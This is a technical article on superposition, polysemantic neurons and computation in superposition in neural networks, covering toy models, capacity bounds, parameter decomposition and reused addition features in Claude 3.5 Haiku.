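Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues made the features sparse because many real features are rare. Most words in a text, for example, don't refer to Martin Luther King.

Before the ReLU, the network's reading of feature i is

readingᵢ = |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

The sum in the middle is the interference from other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but m dimensions allow only m such directions. With more than m features, some directions must overlap.

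The overlaps can be small when there are many dimensions. Shi and colleagues state in their survey of superposition that the largest overlap among n unit vectors in m dimensions is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For 10,000 features in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, this lower bound is only about 0.035. Interference becomes a serious problem when many overlapping features are active at once and their contributions add up.

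### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions at 120° to each other are enough to show how this works:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these vectors is −0.5. The table shows the network's readout when b is zero and every active feature has a value of 1.

| Active features | Hidden vector | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
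| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the network recovers all three values exactly. With two active features, the network activates the right outputs but gives each at half its true value. With all three active, their contributions cancel and the hidden vector is the same as for an input with no active features, so no decoder could distinguish the two inputs.

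The first coordinate of the hidden vector is f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃, so it responds to all three features. If this coordinate were a neuron, it would be polysemantic.

### Why sparsity makes interference affordable

Suppose each of the three features is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. The network could store all three at 120°. Or it could store two at right angles, with no interference, and always guess the average value, p, for the third. The expected squared errors, added up over the three features, are

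all three at 120°: 1.5p²(1 + p)

two stored, one guessed: p(1 − p)

| How often each feature is active | Error with all three at 120° | Error with two stored and one guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

Storing all three features is better whenever p, the probability that each one is active, is below one third. The error from storing all three depends on p² because it occurs only when at least two features are active together, which is uncommon when each is rarely active.

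This advantage depends on the ReLU. Without it, a single active feature would cause false readings of −0.5 for the other two. Even the best linear decoder could explain only two thirds of the variance in each feature, however rare the features were. Linear versions of the toy model never used superposition and stored only the m most important features.

The same reasoning applies to larger networks. If 20 features are each independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on only 1.7% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues show that as features become sparser, the loss depends almost entirely on inputs with at most one active feature. Negative interference does not increase the loss on those inputs.

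### What the trained networks did

With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the trained network's solution depended on sparsity:

- At 0% sparsity, it stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest.
- At 80%, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

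Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so one active feature causes positive readings of about 0.31 for its neighbours. The ReLU removes only negative readings, so the network learned slightly negative values of b to reduce these positive ones. It also learned longer feature directions to compensate for the reduction in the active feature's own reading.

Larger networks, with 20 features in five dimensions and 80 features in 20 dimensions, followed the same pattern. To see how abrupt the change was, the researchers gave a network two features but only one dimension, and varied the sparsity and the importance of one feature. The network either dropped one feature or stored both in opposite directions, and the best solution switched sharply between these options.

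They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. Each feature in the 120° example has 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension. A feature in an opposite pair has half a dimension, and one in a pentagon has two fifths. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats this fraction as the feature's capacity. The total capacity of all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so the network has to give some features less capacity to give others more.

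These networks have no neurons in the usual sense, because no nonlinear function acts on the individual coordinates of h. In a further experiment, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and gave the network ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active on at least half of the inputs, every neuron stored one feature. When each was active on 20% to 50% of inputs, the three most important features each still had their own neuron, while the next three shared the other two neurons. At 5% to 8% of inputs, the network stored eight features and all five neurons were polysemantic.

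Some sharing was unavoidable, because five neurons that each responded to one feature could represent only five features. The researchers trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and showed the one with the lowest loss, so the networks shown are close to the best solutions rather than typical ones. In another experiment, networks used shared neurons to compute absolute values.

### Correlated features

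The features in most of these experiments were independent, but real features often occur together. When they do, interference can make a reading more accurate. Suppose two features always have the same value, f, and the network stores each as the same vector of length 0.71. Each reading then gets 0.5f from its own feature and 0.5f from the other, which add up to f without a ReLU.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found this kind of interference in networks trained on word lists from Wikipedia text. Each feature recorded whether one of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. Related words had similar directions, so "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the months formed a circle. These arrangements were most prominent when the hidden layer was small or when training penalised large weights.

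A simpler test used 12 features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network preserved the circle. With six to ten, it instead arranged the features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove interference. With 12, it gave every feature its own dimension.

The harm from an overlap therefore depends on the data as well as on the angle. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes a measure called effective interference, which is zero for two features that are never active together, regardless of the angle between them. The measure leaves out false readings for inactive features, such as the −0.5 in the 120° example, which the decoder still has to remove.

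### Shared neurons without interference

Two features in two dimensions are enough to show how neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose each feature starts with its own neuron, and the network then rotates both directions by 45°:

w₁ = (0.71, 0.71), w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71)

neuron 1 = 0.71(f₁ − f₂)

neuron 2 = 0.71(f₁ + f₂)

Both neurons now respond to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so the reading for feature 1 is

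0.71 × neuron 1 + 0.71 × neuron 2 = f₁

Feature 2 contributes nothing to this reading, and a similar sum recovers f₂ exactly.

Ablation doesn't reveal the difference. If a researcher sets neuron 1 to zero, both readings become (f₁ + f₂)/2, even though the features didn't interfere with each other before the ablation. Ablating a neuron can therefore damage two tasks even when their features are completely separate.

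Rotating the 120° example by 90° moves w₁ to (0, 1), so the first coordinate responds to only two of the three features. The rotation doesn't change the overlaps between the features. The choice of axes therefore affects how polysemantic a coordinate looks, but not the interference, which depends on the angles between features.

This matters most for the residual stream, where nothing in the basic architecture favours one set of axes over another. In an MLP block, the nonlinear function encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a network can multiply two numbers by using

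xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

Some neurons could help compute the square of x + y and others the square of x − y. All of them would respond to both x and y, although the problem has only two dimensions.

### Incidental polysemanticity

Two features can also end up on one neuron by accident, even when the network has neurons to spare. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report, demonstrates this in a network similar to the first toy model. It has at least as many neurons as features, and every training input contains exactly one active feature. Training also penalises the total size of the hidden activations, which produces the accident in four steps:

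1. The weights start at random, so each feature has a slightly larger weight on one neuron than on the others.
2. The penalty pulls all of a feature's weights towards zero with equal force, but the pressure to store the feature pushes large weights up more than small ones. Eventually only the largest weight is left.
3. For any two features, there is a 1/m chance that their largest weights are on the same one of the m neurons.
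4. If these two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of the weights shrinks. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output keeps the features apart, so training has no reason to separate them.

About half of these collisions should therefore survive. With n features,

expected number of shared neurons ≈ n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, this predicts 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons and four in a network with 4,096. In experiments across this range of widths, the number of polysemantic neurons was close to the prediction. Adding neurons removes the sharing slowly, because some collisions remain likely until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

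In a comment published with the report, a reader objected that the result probably depends on showing the network one feature at a time. If two features were often active together, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training might move them to separate neurons. The researchers agreed that this should be tested, but argued that most unrelated features rarely occur together in real data. Their penalty on activations is also uncommon in practice, but *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that noise in the neurons can produce polysemanticity too.

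Training noise may also lead to polysemantic neurons by encouraging a network to store features redundantly across several neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the hypothesis that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, has this effect.

### A definition based on recovery

Because neurons can be misleading, Prieto and colleagues define superposition by the directions of the features and by whether a decoder can recover them. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

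- Every feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set.
- A single decoder recovers every feature to within a chosen tolerance ε, so that R² is at least 1 − ε.

For each feature,

R² = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the feature)

The rotated pair fails the overlap condition. Incidental polysemanticity is harder to exclude. Two features with opposite signs on one neuron do overlap, and a ReLU can recover both if they are never active together, so they can meet both conditions even in a network with thousands of unused neurons.

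Shi and colleagues adopt this definition and add a count, the packing degree:

packing degree = largest number of features that meet both conditions / number of dimensions

A packing degree above 1 means the layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, the packing degree cannot exceed 0.0625, however many neurons the features share.

The packing degree also depends on which decoders are allowed. In the 120° example, if each feature is active 1% of the time, the ReLU decoder has an R² of 0.995 for every feature. With a tolerance of 0.01, all three features qualify and the packing degree is 3/2. The best linear decoder has an R² of only 0.67, so none qualify and the packing degree is 0. A poor score from a linear probe (a linear decoder trained to predict one property) therefore does not prove that the network lacks the feature.

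More powerful decoders can recover more. If no more than two of the three features were ever active, a decoder designed for that case could work out both values exactly, whereas the ReLU decoder halves them when they are equal. Shi and colleagues report a similar gap for large layers. The number of dimensions needed to recover any k active features at once grows almost as fast as k² for a single linear decoder, but only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor, for methods that search for the few active features. A researcher's decoder might therefore recover features that the next layer of the network could not.

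### Evidence needed in a trained network

Researchers don't know a language model's features or their directions in advance. Elhage and colleagues argued for superposition in real networks by comparing their toy models with patterns already known from real networks. For example, later layers of the image model InceptionV1 have more polysemantic neurons. This fits the prediction that rarer features lead to more sharing, if later layers represent rarer things. But the comparison is indirect, and Elhage and colleagues listed a statistical test for superposition as an open question. Shi and colleagues report that no one has yet measured how much superposition and its rival explanations each contribute to polysemantic neurons in trained models.

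Counting how many meanings each neuron appears to have would not settle the question. The survey cites an experiment in which the inputs that most activated a random direction formed coherent patterns about as often as the inputs that most activated a trained neuron. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) adds that a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts because one word expresses all of them. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and about rivers may only be detecting the word.

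The definition suggests a more direct test, in which researchers would identify more features than a layer has dimensions, estimate their directions and show that one stated decoder recovers all of them accurately. To show that the network also uses these features, researchers would have to change them and observe the expected effects on its behaviour. Recovery alone can't show this, since probes can read many properties even from networks with random weights.

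Gurnee and colleagues (2023) came closer to such a test in the Pythia models, according to Shi and colleagues. In early layers, individual neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations. Gurnee and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, but they did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons. The neurons might also be responding to combinations of simpler features.

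Sparse autoencoders don't provide the missing count either, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary and several of its directions may describe the same feature. The survey also reports that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. So although Li and Subramani used dictionaries of about 16,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 2B, that isn't evidence that each layer represents 16,000 features.

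If features are in superposition, we expect circuits to share units, but finding shared heads or neurons is not enough to establish superposition. The overlap between two circuits doesn't measure the angles between their features or the number of features a decoder could recover.

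## Networks that run many circuits on the same neurons

The toy models mostly stored features and read them back, but a network also has to compute with its features. It can compute more functions than it has neurons if each neuron takes part in many unrelated functions, which is called computation in superposition. Circuits could then share neurons without having any function in common. Researchers have proved that such networks can exist and calculated how much they can compute, but there is much less evidence that training produces them.

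### Computing the AND of every pair

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, considered a network that has to compute the AND of every pair of features. The AND of two features is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute one AND exactly:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so this approach would take 499,500 neurons. If only a few features are active at a time, a network can manage with far fewer:

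1. Connect each neuron to a random set of features, with a weight of 1 for each feature in the set and 0 for the rest.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. Its output is then the number of active features in its set minus 1, or zero if none are active.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

A neuron responds to any two active features in its set, so its output alone doesn't identify the pair. But the neurons connected to a given pair share few other features, so another active pair will rarely activate many of them at once. Averaging their outputs dilutes the few false responses.

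Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and 1,000 features, and each neuron has a 5% chance of connecting to any given feature. Each neuron then connects to about 50 features and takes part in about 1,250 ANDs, and each AND uses about 25 neurons. The table shows the average reading for different pairs.

| Features in the pair | Correct answer | Reading with 3 active features in total | Reading with 10 active features in total |
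|---|---|---|---|
| Both active | 1 | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| One active | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Neither active | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

In the proof, the chance of a connection is log² m/√d, where m is the number of features and d is the number of neurons. To keep every error below ε, the network needs about log⁸ m/ε² neurons. This grows much more slowly than the number of pairs, but it is larger than the number of pairs when there are few features. With natural logarithms, a constant of 1 and the loosest tolerance (ε = 1), 1,000 features need 5.2 million neurons, about ten times the number of pairs. The proof guarantees fewer neurons than pairs only above roughly 10,000 features. The example needs fewer neurons because it keeps only the average error low.

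The input features can also be in superposition. The neurons then receive some interference along with each feature, and the number of neurons needed grows roughly as √m. This interference would accumulate over several layers, so Hänni and colleagues follow each AND layer with an error-correction layer, which rewrites the features with less interference. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of active features, a deep network of width d can then imitate a logic circuit of width d^1.5. For 1,000 neurons per layer, that is about 32,000 gates per layer.

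They also proved that a linear probe can read the AND of any two features from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. A probe can therefore find an AND that the network never uses.

### Upper and lower bounds

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on this kind of sharing by counting. Suppose the network has to compute a particular list of m′ ANDs. Different lists require different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to specify the list, which takes at least about m′ log m′ bits. A layer that connects n inputs to n neurons has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, then

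n ≥ about √(m′ log m′)

They also constructed a network that needs about √m′ × log m′ neurons and makes no errors as long as the number of active features stays below a fixed limit. The table gives values for one million ANDs, with base-2 logarithms and the unspecified constants set to 1.

| Method | Neurons |
|---|---|
| One neuron for each AND | 1,000,000 |
| Adler and Shavit's construction | 20,000 |
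| Lower bound for any network of this kind | 4,500 |
| Storing a million features without computing them | 20 |

A layer of n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, or about 7.5 million for 10,000 neurons. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number it can compute grows only about as fast as its number of weights.

The one-layer construction by Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons than this lower bound because each AND has its own readout. Adler and Shavit require the outputs to be in superposition too, so that the next layer can use them.

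Adler and Shavit's construction depends on how many outputs each input affects. If no input affects more than m′^¼ of the m′ outputs (about 32 out of a million), the network gives each output a small set of neurons, called a computational channel. It copies the relevant inputs into the channel and computes their AND there. The channels overlap, so each neuron belongs to many of them. Inputs that affect more outputs need other techniques. Adler and Shavit report that later work found such channels in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

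Sharing also makes errors occur together. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions a layer needs to store features in random directions for separate readouts to compute every pairwise AND. For a million features with ten active, their formulas give about 1,400 dimensions for all the outputs to be correct almost always, and about 1,500 for the expected number of errors to approach zero. The second requirement is stricter because a rare bad reading of one feature affects every AND that includes it and can cause many errors at once.

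### Whole circuits in superposition

The same approach works for larger computations than a single AND. In 2024, researchers proposed a framework called circuits in superposition, which fits many small networks into a large one that has too few neurons to give each small network a separate set. Suppose T small networks each have d neurons per layer, and the large network has D neurons per layer, where D is less than T × d. Assume also that at most z of the small networks receive an input at once.

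Each neuron in a small network has copies on several neurons in the large network, and each neuron in the large network holds copies from many small networks. The large network's weights are the sum of the weights for all these copies. To read a small network's neuron, the next layer averages its copies. If another active small network is using the same large-network neuron as one of the copies, that copy will be wrong, but the average will change only slightly.

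The researchers later found that their error calculation was wrong for networks with several layers. A small network with no input should stay inactive, but active networks that share its neurons leak activity into it. In the next layer, the leaked activity passes through the inactive network's weights and returns to the active ones as noise. Since most small networks are inactive, this noise comes from many sources. If nothing suppressed it, it would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. If the small networks had four times as many neurons in total as the large one, the noise would double at every layer and be about 1,000 times as large after ten layers.

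The corrected version assigns copies so that small neurons from different networks have at most one large neuron in common. Each small network also uses only a small fraction of the large network's neurons. As long as the noise is small, a large neuron that serves only inactive networks then stays at or below zero before the ReLU, so it outputs zero and passes on no noise. Noise can continue only through neurons that an active network is using. The assignments also change at every layer, so the same small networks don't repeatedly interfere with each other.

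Ignoring logarithmic factors, the corrected capacity is

maximum T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

The original version had z in place of z². Under both formulas, the number of small networks grows in proportion to D², the number of weights in the large network. With D = 10,000, d = 10 and z = 3, the corrected formula gives about 110,000 small networks, compared with 1,000 if each had its own neurons.

This figure is optimistic, because at that point the errors are at least as large as the signal. Including the logarithmic factor and keeping the worst errors below a quarter of the signal reduces it to about 1,000, if the unknown constants are 1, so sharing neurons gains nothing. With D = 100,000, the same calculation gives about 63,000 small networks, compared with 10,000 on separate neurons. Sharing therefore has a clear advantage in very wide networks, but the advantage may be small at ordinary sizes.

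If exactly one circuit runs at a time, a network can avoid noise completely. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes layers divided into blocks of neurons, where the input includes labels for two blocks. A large negative bias switches off all the other blocks, and the data passes back and forth between the chosen two. Each pair of blocks runs a different circuit. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, layers of 21 neurons can hold 64 circuits this way, in groups of eight that start from or arrive at exactly the same neurons. The circuits in a group can still compute unrelated functions.

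### The dispute over compressed computation

None of these constructions shows that training would find such a solution. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a small trained network that seemed to have learned one. It had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, most of them zero at any time, using only 50 neurons. They called this compressed computation.

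A network could use its 50 neurons to compute half of the functions perfectly and ignore the rest. For an input drawn evenly from −1 to 1, ignoring a function gives an average squared error of 1/6. Half of the functions have this error, so the average across all of them is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 functions.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to a different source. The network represented its inputs as random directions that were not quite perpendicular, and a residual connection copied them to the output. This mixed a little of each input into the others. The neurons were in effect learning

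target = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the mixing they had to correct. Without M, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. Increasing M improved its result, up to a point. When the researchers took a network trained with the mixing and continued training it without the mixing, the advantage disappeared immediately.

The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the 50 directions with the largest eigenvalues of M. A solution the researchers built from M alone beat the baseline too, but did not fully match the trained network. The 50 neurons seem to have lowered the error mainly by correcting the mixing.

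Later in 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim obtained the opposite result in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim had also worked on the earlier critique. The two researchers removed the residual connection, so there was no mixing to correct, and trained the network to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead of its square.

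The exponent in the loss can change which solution training favours. Suppose one solution has errors of 0 and 1 on two functions, while another has an error of 0.8 on both. Their average squared errors are 0.5 and 0.64, so training on squared error favours the first. Their average fourth-power errors are 0.5 and 0.41, so training on fourth powers favours the second.

The network computed half of the 100 functions and ignored the others when it was trained on squared error. Training on the fourth power of the error led it to compute all 100 about equally well, with a loss about one twenty-sixth that of the best tested solution without superposition. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also produced evenly spread errors.

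Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network did this. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which serves as its code. Each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. The output layer recognises the code and produces a value slightly smaller than the correct one, which limits the false outputs caused by shared neurons. When they moved one input's activations onto the neurons of another input's code, the strongest output became the one for the second input in every case they tried.

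This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and the codes resemble the random sets in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. But the network has only one layer of neurons, so it doesn't need to control noise that builds up across layers. Language models also train on a different objective, next-token prediction, so neither the squared-error result nor the fourth-power result shows what language models learn.

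There is some indirect evidence that language models correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite, as weak evidence, a finding that small changes to GPT-2 small's activations barely affect its output. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites more recent experiments that found signs of error correction for specific features in large language models. Error correction would help a network compute in superposition, but it could also be needed for other reasons.

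### Dense solutions and shortcuts

Training on the AND task can produce a solution unlike the theoretical one. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and a separate readout for each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs. Three inputs were active at a time. Every neuron was connected to all the inputs rather than a few, with one of two weights for each input, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of them and −0.25 for the rest.

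For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to their weights. The table gives each group's output with a bias of 0.05, leaving out noise from other inputs.

| Active inputs | A: both weights positive | B: only the first positive | C: only the second positive | D: both negative | 4 × (A − B − C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
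| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column equals the AND. The same neurons can compute the AND of another pair because the readout divides them into four different groups. Every neuron therefore contributes to every output. This remained true even when the network had enough neurons to use a separate one for each AND.

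Newgas estimates that the variance of the noise falls as 1/d in this dense solution, but only as about 1/√d in the sparse construction, so the dense solution is more accurate when there are many neurons and few active inputs. With ten or more active inputs, training began to favour cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying by 0.4.

The inputs in this experiment were not in superposition, and the network had only one layer of ReLU neurons. "Circuits in Superposition" predicts sparse connections in deeper networks, because any connection that carries a signal also carries noise. In preliminary experiments with one-layer networks, sparse connections appeared only after noise was added to the inputs to imitate the effect of earlier layers.

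A network can also avoid superposition by finding a shortcut. In another toy task, the network receives a first name and a last name and has to recognise the names of eight famous athletes. Six neurons can do this in superposition. Each neuron responds to four of the athletes, and each athlete activates three neurons. A mismatched pair such as "Peyton Ruth" activates at most two, so the network can reject any name that activates fewer than three. The number of neurons needed grows slowly, reaching 12 for 64 athletes.

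When researchers trained a six-neuron network, some of its neurons used this method and the others used arithmetic. Suppose "Peyton" counts as +2 and "Manning" as −2, while "Babe" counts as +1 and "Ruth" as −1. A first and last name then add up to zero only when they belong to the same athlete. Two neurons, one for positive sums and one for negative sums, can reject every mismatch, however many athletes there are, provided that no two athletes share a first or last name.

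Both methods reuse the same neurons for many names, but in different ways. In the first, each neuron responds to an arbitrary set of athletes. In the second, for every athlete, the two neurons check whether the sum is zero.

### Splitting weights into mechanisms

If many circuits share each neuron, researchers need some other way to separate them. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts that could each be a mechanism. Braun and colleagues set three requirements:

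- The parts must add up to the original weights.
- Any one input should need as few parts as possible.
- Each part should be simple, using few directions and few layers.

One method uses gradients to estimate how much each part of a network contributes to the output for a given input. It keeps only the most important parts and trains them to reproduce the original output. On a toy model of superposition, it recovered one part per feature, even though the features' directions overlapped.

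It also recovered a part for each function in the compressed-computation network. That result is less informative now that Bhagat and colleagues have shown the network probably did not compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test decomposition methods on their own network, where they know most of the mechanism.

The latest version, from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, works on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It splits each weight matrix into pieces that read one direction and write one direction:

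W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

There can be more pieces than dimensions, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that are in superposition. To test whether an input does not need certain pieces, the method removes them in many combinations, including ones chosen to disrupt the output as much as possible. This test is stricter than removing them all at once, which could leave the output unchanged only because their effects cancel.

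The researchers found about 10,000 pieces in use across the model, with an average of 205 mattering at each position in the text. Computation in superposition requires this pattern, in which many mechanisms are available but few are used at any one position. But the pattern would also occur in a network where each mechanism had its own neurons.

The number of pieces doesn't settle whether the model uses superposition. The model has 24 weight matrices, each of rank at most 768, so even singular value decomposition could split them into as many as 18,432 pieces. The 10,000 pieces are fewer than that, and fewer than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons. The true number of mechanisms could be higher than 10,000, because some pieces seemed to combine two unrelated computations. In the 64-circuit example, all eight circuits in a group could merge into a single piece. The researchers added a penalty to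 discourage this, but they aren't confident it is the best one.

The reconstruction is also incomplete. The model's loss was 2.72 with all the pieces in place, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important pieces for each input, it rose to 2.94 to 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about 8% to 12% of its training. A longer search could still find combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces that drastically changed the output.

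### Predictions for measured overlap

In the AND example with 10,000 neurons, ablating one neuron would slightly damage about 1,250 ANDs, most of which have no features in common. Each would lose one of its roughly 25 neurons, lowering its reading by about 4% when both features are active. In the network trained on the fourth power of the error, ablating one neuron would affect 10 to 12 of the 100 functions, and each would lose about a fifth of its code. In the dense AND network, it would affect every output. Ablating one neuron should therefore harm unrelated tasks in all three networks, but the number of tasks affected differs greatly.

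By contrast, ablating all 25 neurons in the circuit for one AND would eliminate that AND. Another AND that shares one feature with it would lose about 5% of its neurons, and one that shares no features would lose about 0.25%. A circuit can thus be highly specific even though each of its neurons is also part of hundreds of other circuits. The specific neuron circuits that Li and Subramani found could come from this kind of sparse sharing or from separate neurons for each task.

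Overlap also depends on the size of the task. If two tasks each use 200 ANDs on entirely different features, each involves about 39% of the neurons, and their Jaccard index is about 0.25, the same as for random sets of that size. Large circuits should therefore overlap substantially even if they share neurons sparsely and at random. A much larger overlap would need another explanation, such as a common function or neurons that take part in unusually many circuits.

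These constructions also work only when few circuits are active at once. In the AND example, three active features give only about 70 of the 10,000 neurons (0.7%) a nonzero output, whereas GPT-2's MLP neurons are active about 20% of the time. This doesn't rule out superposition, because many neurons can be active even when few circuits are. A network can also suppress noise with pairs of active neurons. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) stays at 1 for any x above 1, so small changes in x there don't affect the output.

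Interference should also grow as more circuits run at once. In the AND example, increasing the number of active features from three to ten raises the average false reading for pairs with one active feature from 0.10 to 0.45. Researchers could look for a similar effect in a language model by putting the same task in two sets of equally long prompts, one that activates many unrelated circuits and one that activates few. If the circuits interfere, the model should do worse on the first set, even with every neuron intact.

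## Single features reused across contexts

A neuron shared by unrelated circuits may have no single function. A feature is supposed to have one, so a feature used in very different texts is better evidence of function reuse than a shared neuron. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. One helps the model add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it is also active in astronomical tables and journal citations.

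### How an attribution graph works

The method comes from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLP blocks using a large dictionary of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

imitated MLP output at layer ℓ = Σᵢ (activation of feature i) × (output vector of feature i for layer ℓ)

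The sum covers all features that read at layer ℓ or earlier. Training penalises both errors in the imitation and active features, which keeps the number of active features small. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

An attribution graph shows how the active features lead to the model's answer on one prompt. The researchers build it in four steps:

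1. They run the original model on the prompt and fix its attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values from that run.
2. They replace the MLP blocks with the features. At each position and layer, an error node supplies whatever the features miss, so the activations match the original model exactly.
3. They draw an edge from each active feature to the later features it affects. The strength of the edge is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight, which is constant for that prompt.
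4. They remove nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%.

The researchers then group related features by hand and test the graph by changing those features in the original model.

### Parallel paths for 36 + 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along parallel paths. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate the 6 + 9 feature, which promotes sums ending in 5. On another, features for the rough size of each number lead to a feature for sums near 92. The paths combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

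The 6 + 9 feature is an intermediate step that the model could not easily skip. Suppose a single feature had to detect every pair of digits that adds up to 5. It receives one contribution from each digit and is active if the total is positive. For any such feature,

input for (1, 4) + input for (2, 3) = input for (1, 3) + input for (2, 4)

because each digit appears once on both sides. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. The model therefore needs features for particular combinations first, and later features can collect the combinations that give the same sum.

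Suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment is stronger evidence for separate paths than for any exact account of how they combine.

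### The addition feature in other texts

Lindsey and colleagues then looked at ordinary texts in which the 6 + 9 feature was active. Many contained no written sum, but adding 6 and 9 often helped predict the next number. In one astronomical table, each measurement period lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where a period had started at minute 6 and the model had to predict its end, minute 45. In a table of monthly costs that rose by about $9,000 each time, it was active at the entry after $26,880, which was $35,820.

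The feature was also active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of an article from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph for this citation contained five recognisable features from the simple arithmetic graphs, along with others for the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

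This is strong evidence of function reuse because the researchers worked out what a part did in one setting and correctly predicted its effect in another, as in the repair of the colour circuit in GPT-2 Medium. For the two tables, they report only that the feature was active. They also could not explain how the model determines that a text calls for addition, or which numbers to add.

Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a 6 + 9 feature for one that detected any sum ending in 5. They corrected the label by checking when the feature was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Example texts alone would have been misleading. The distinction matters because a feature that only promotes the digit 5 could be active in many texts that involve no addition.

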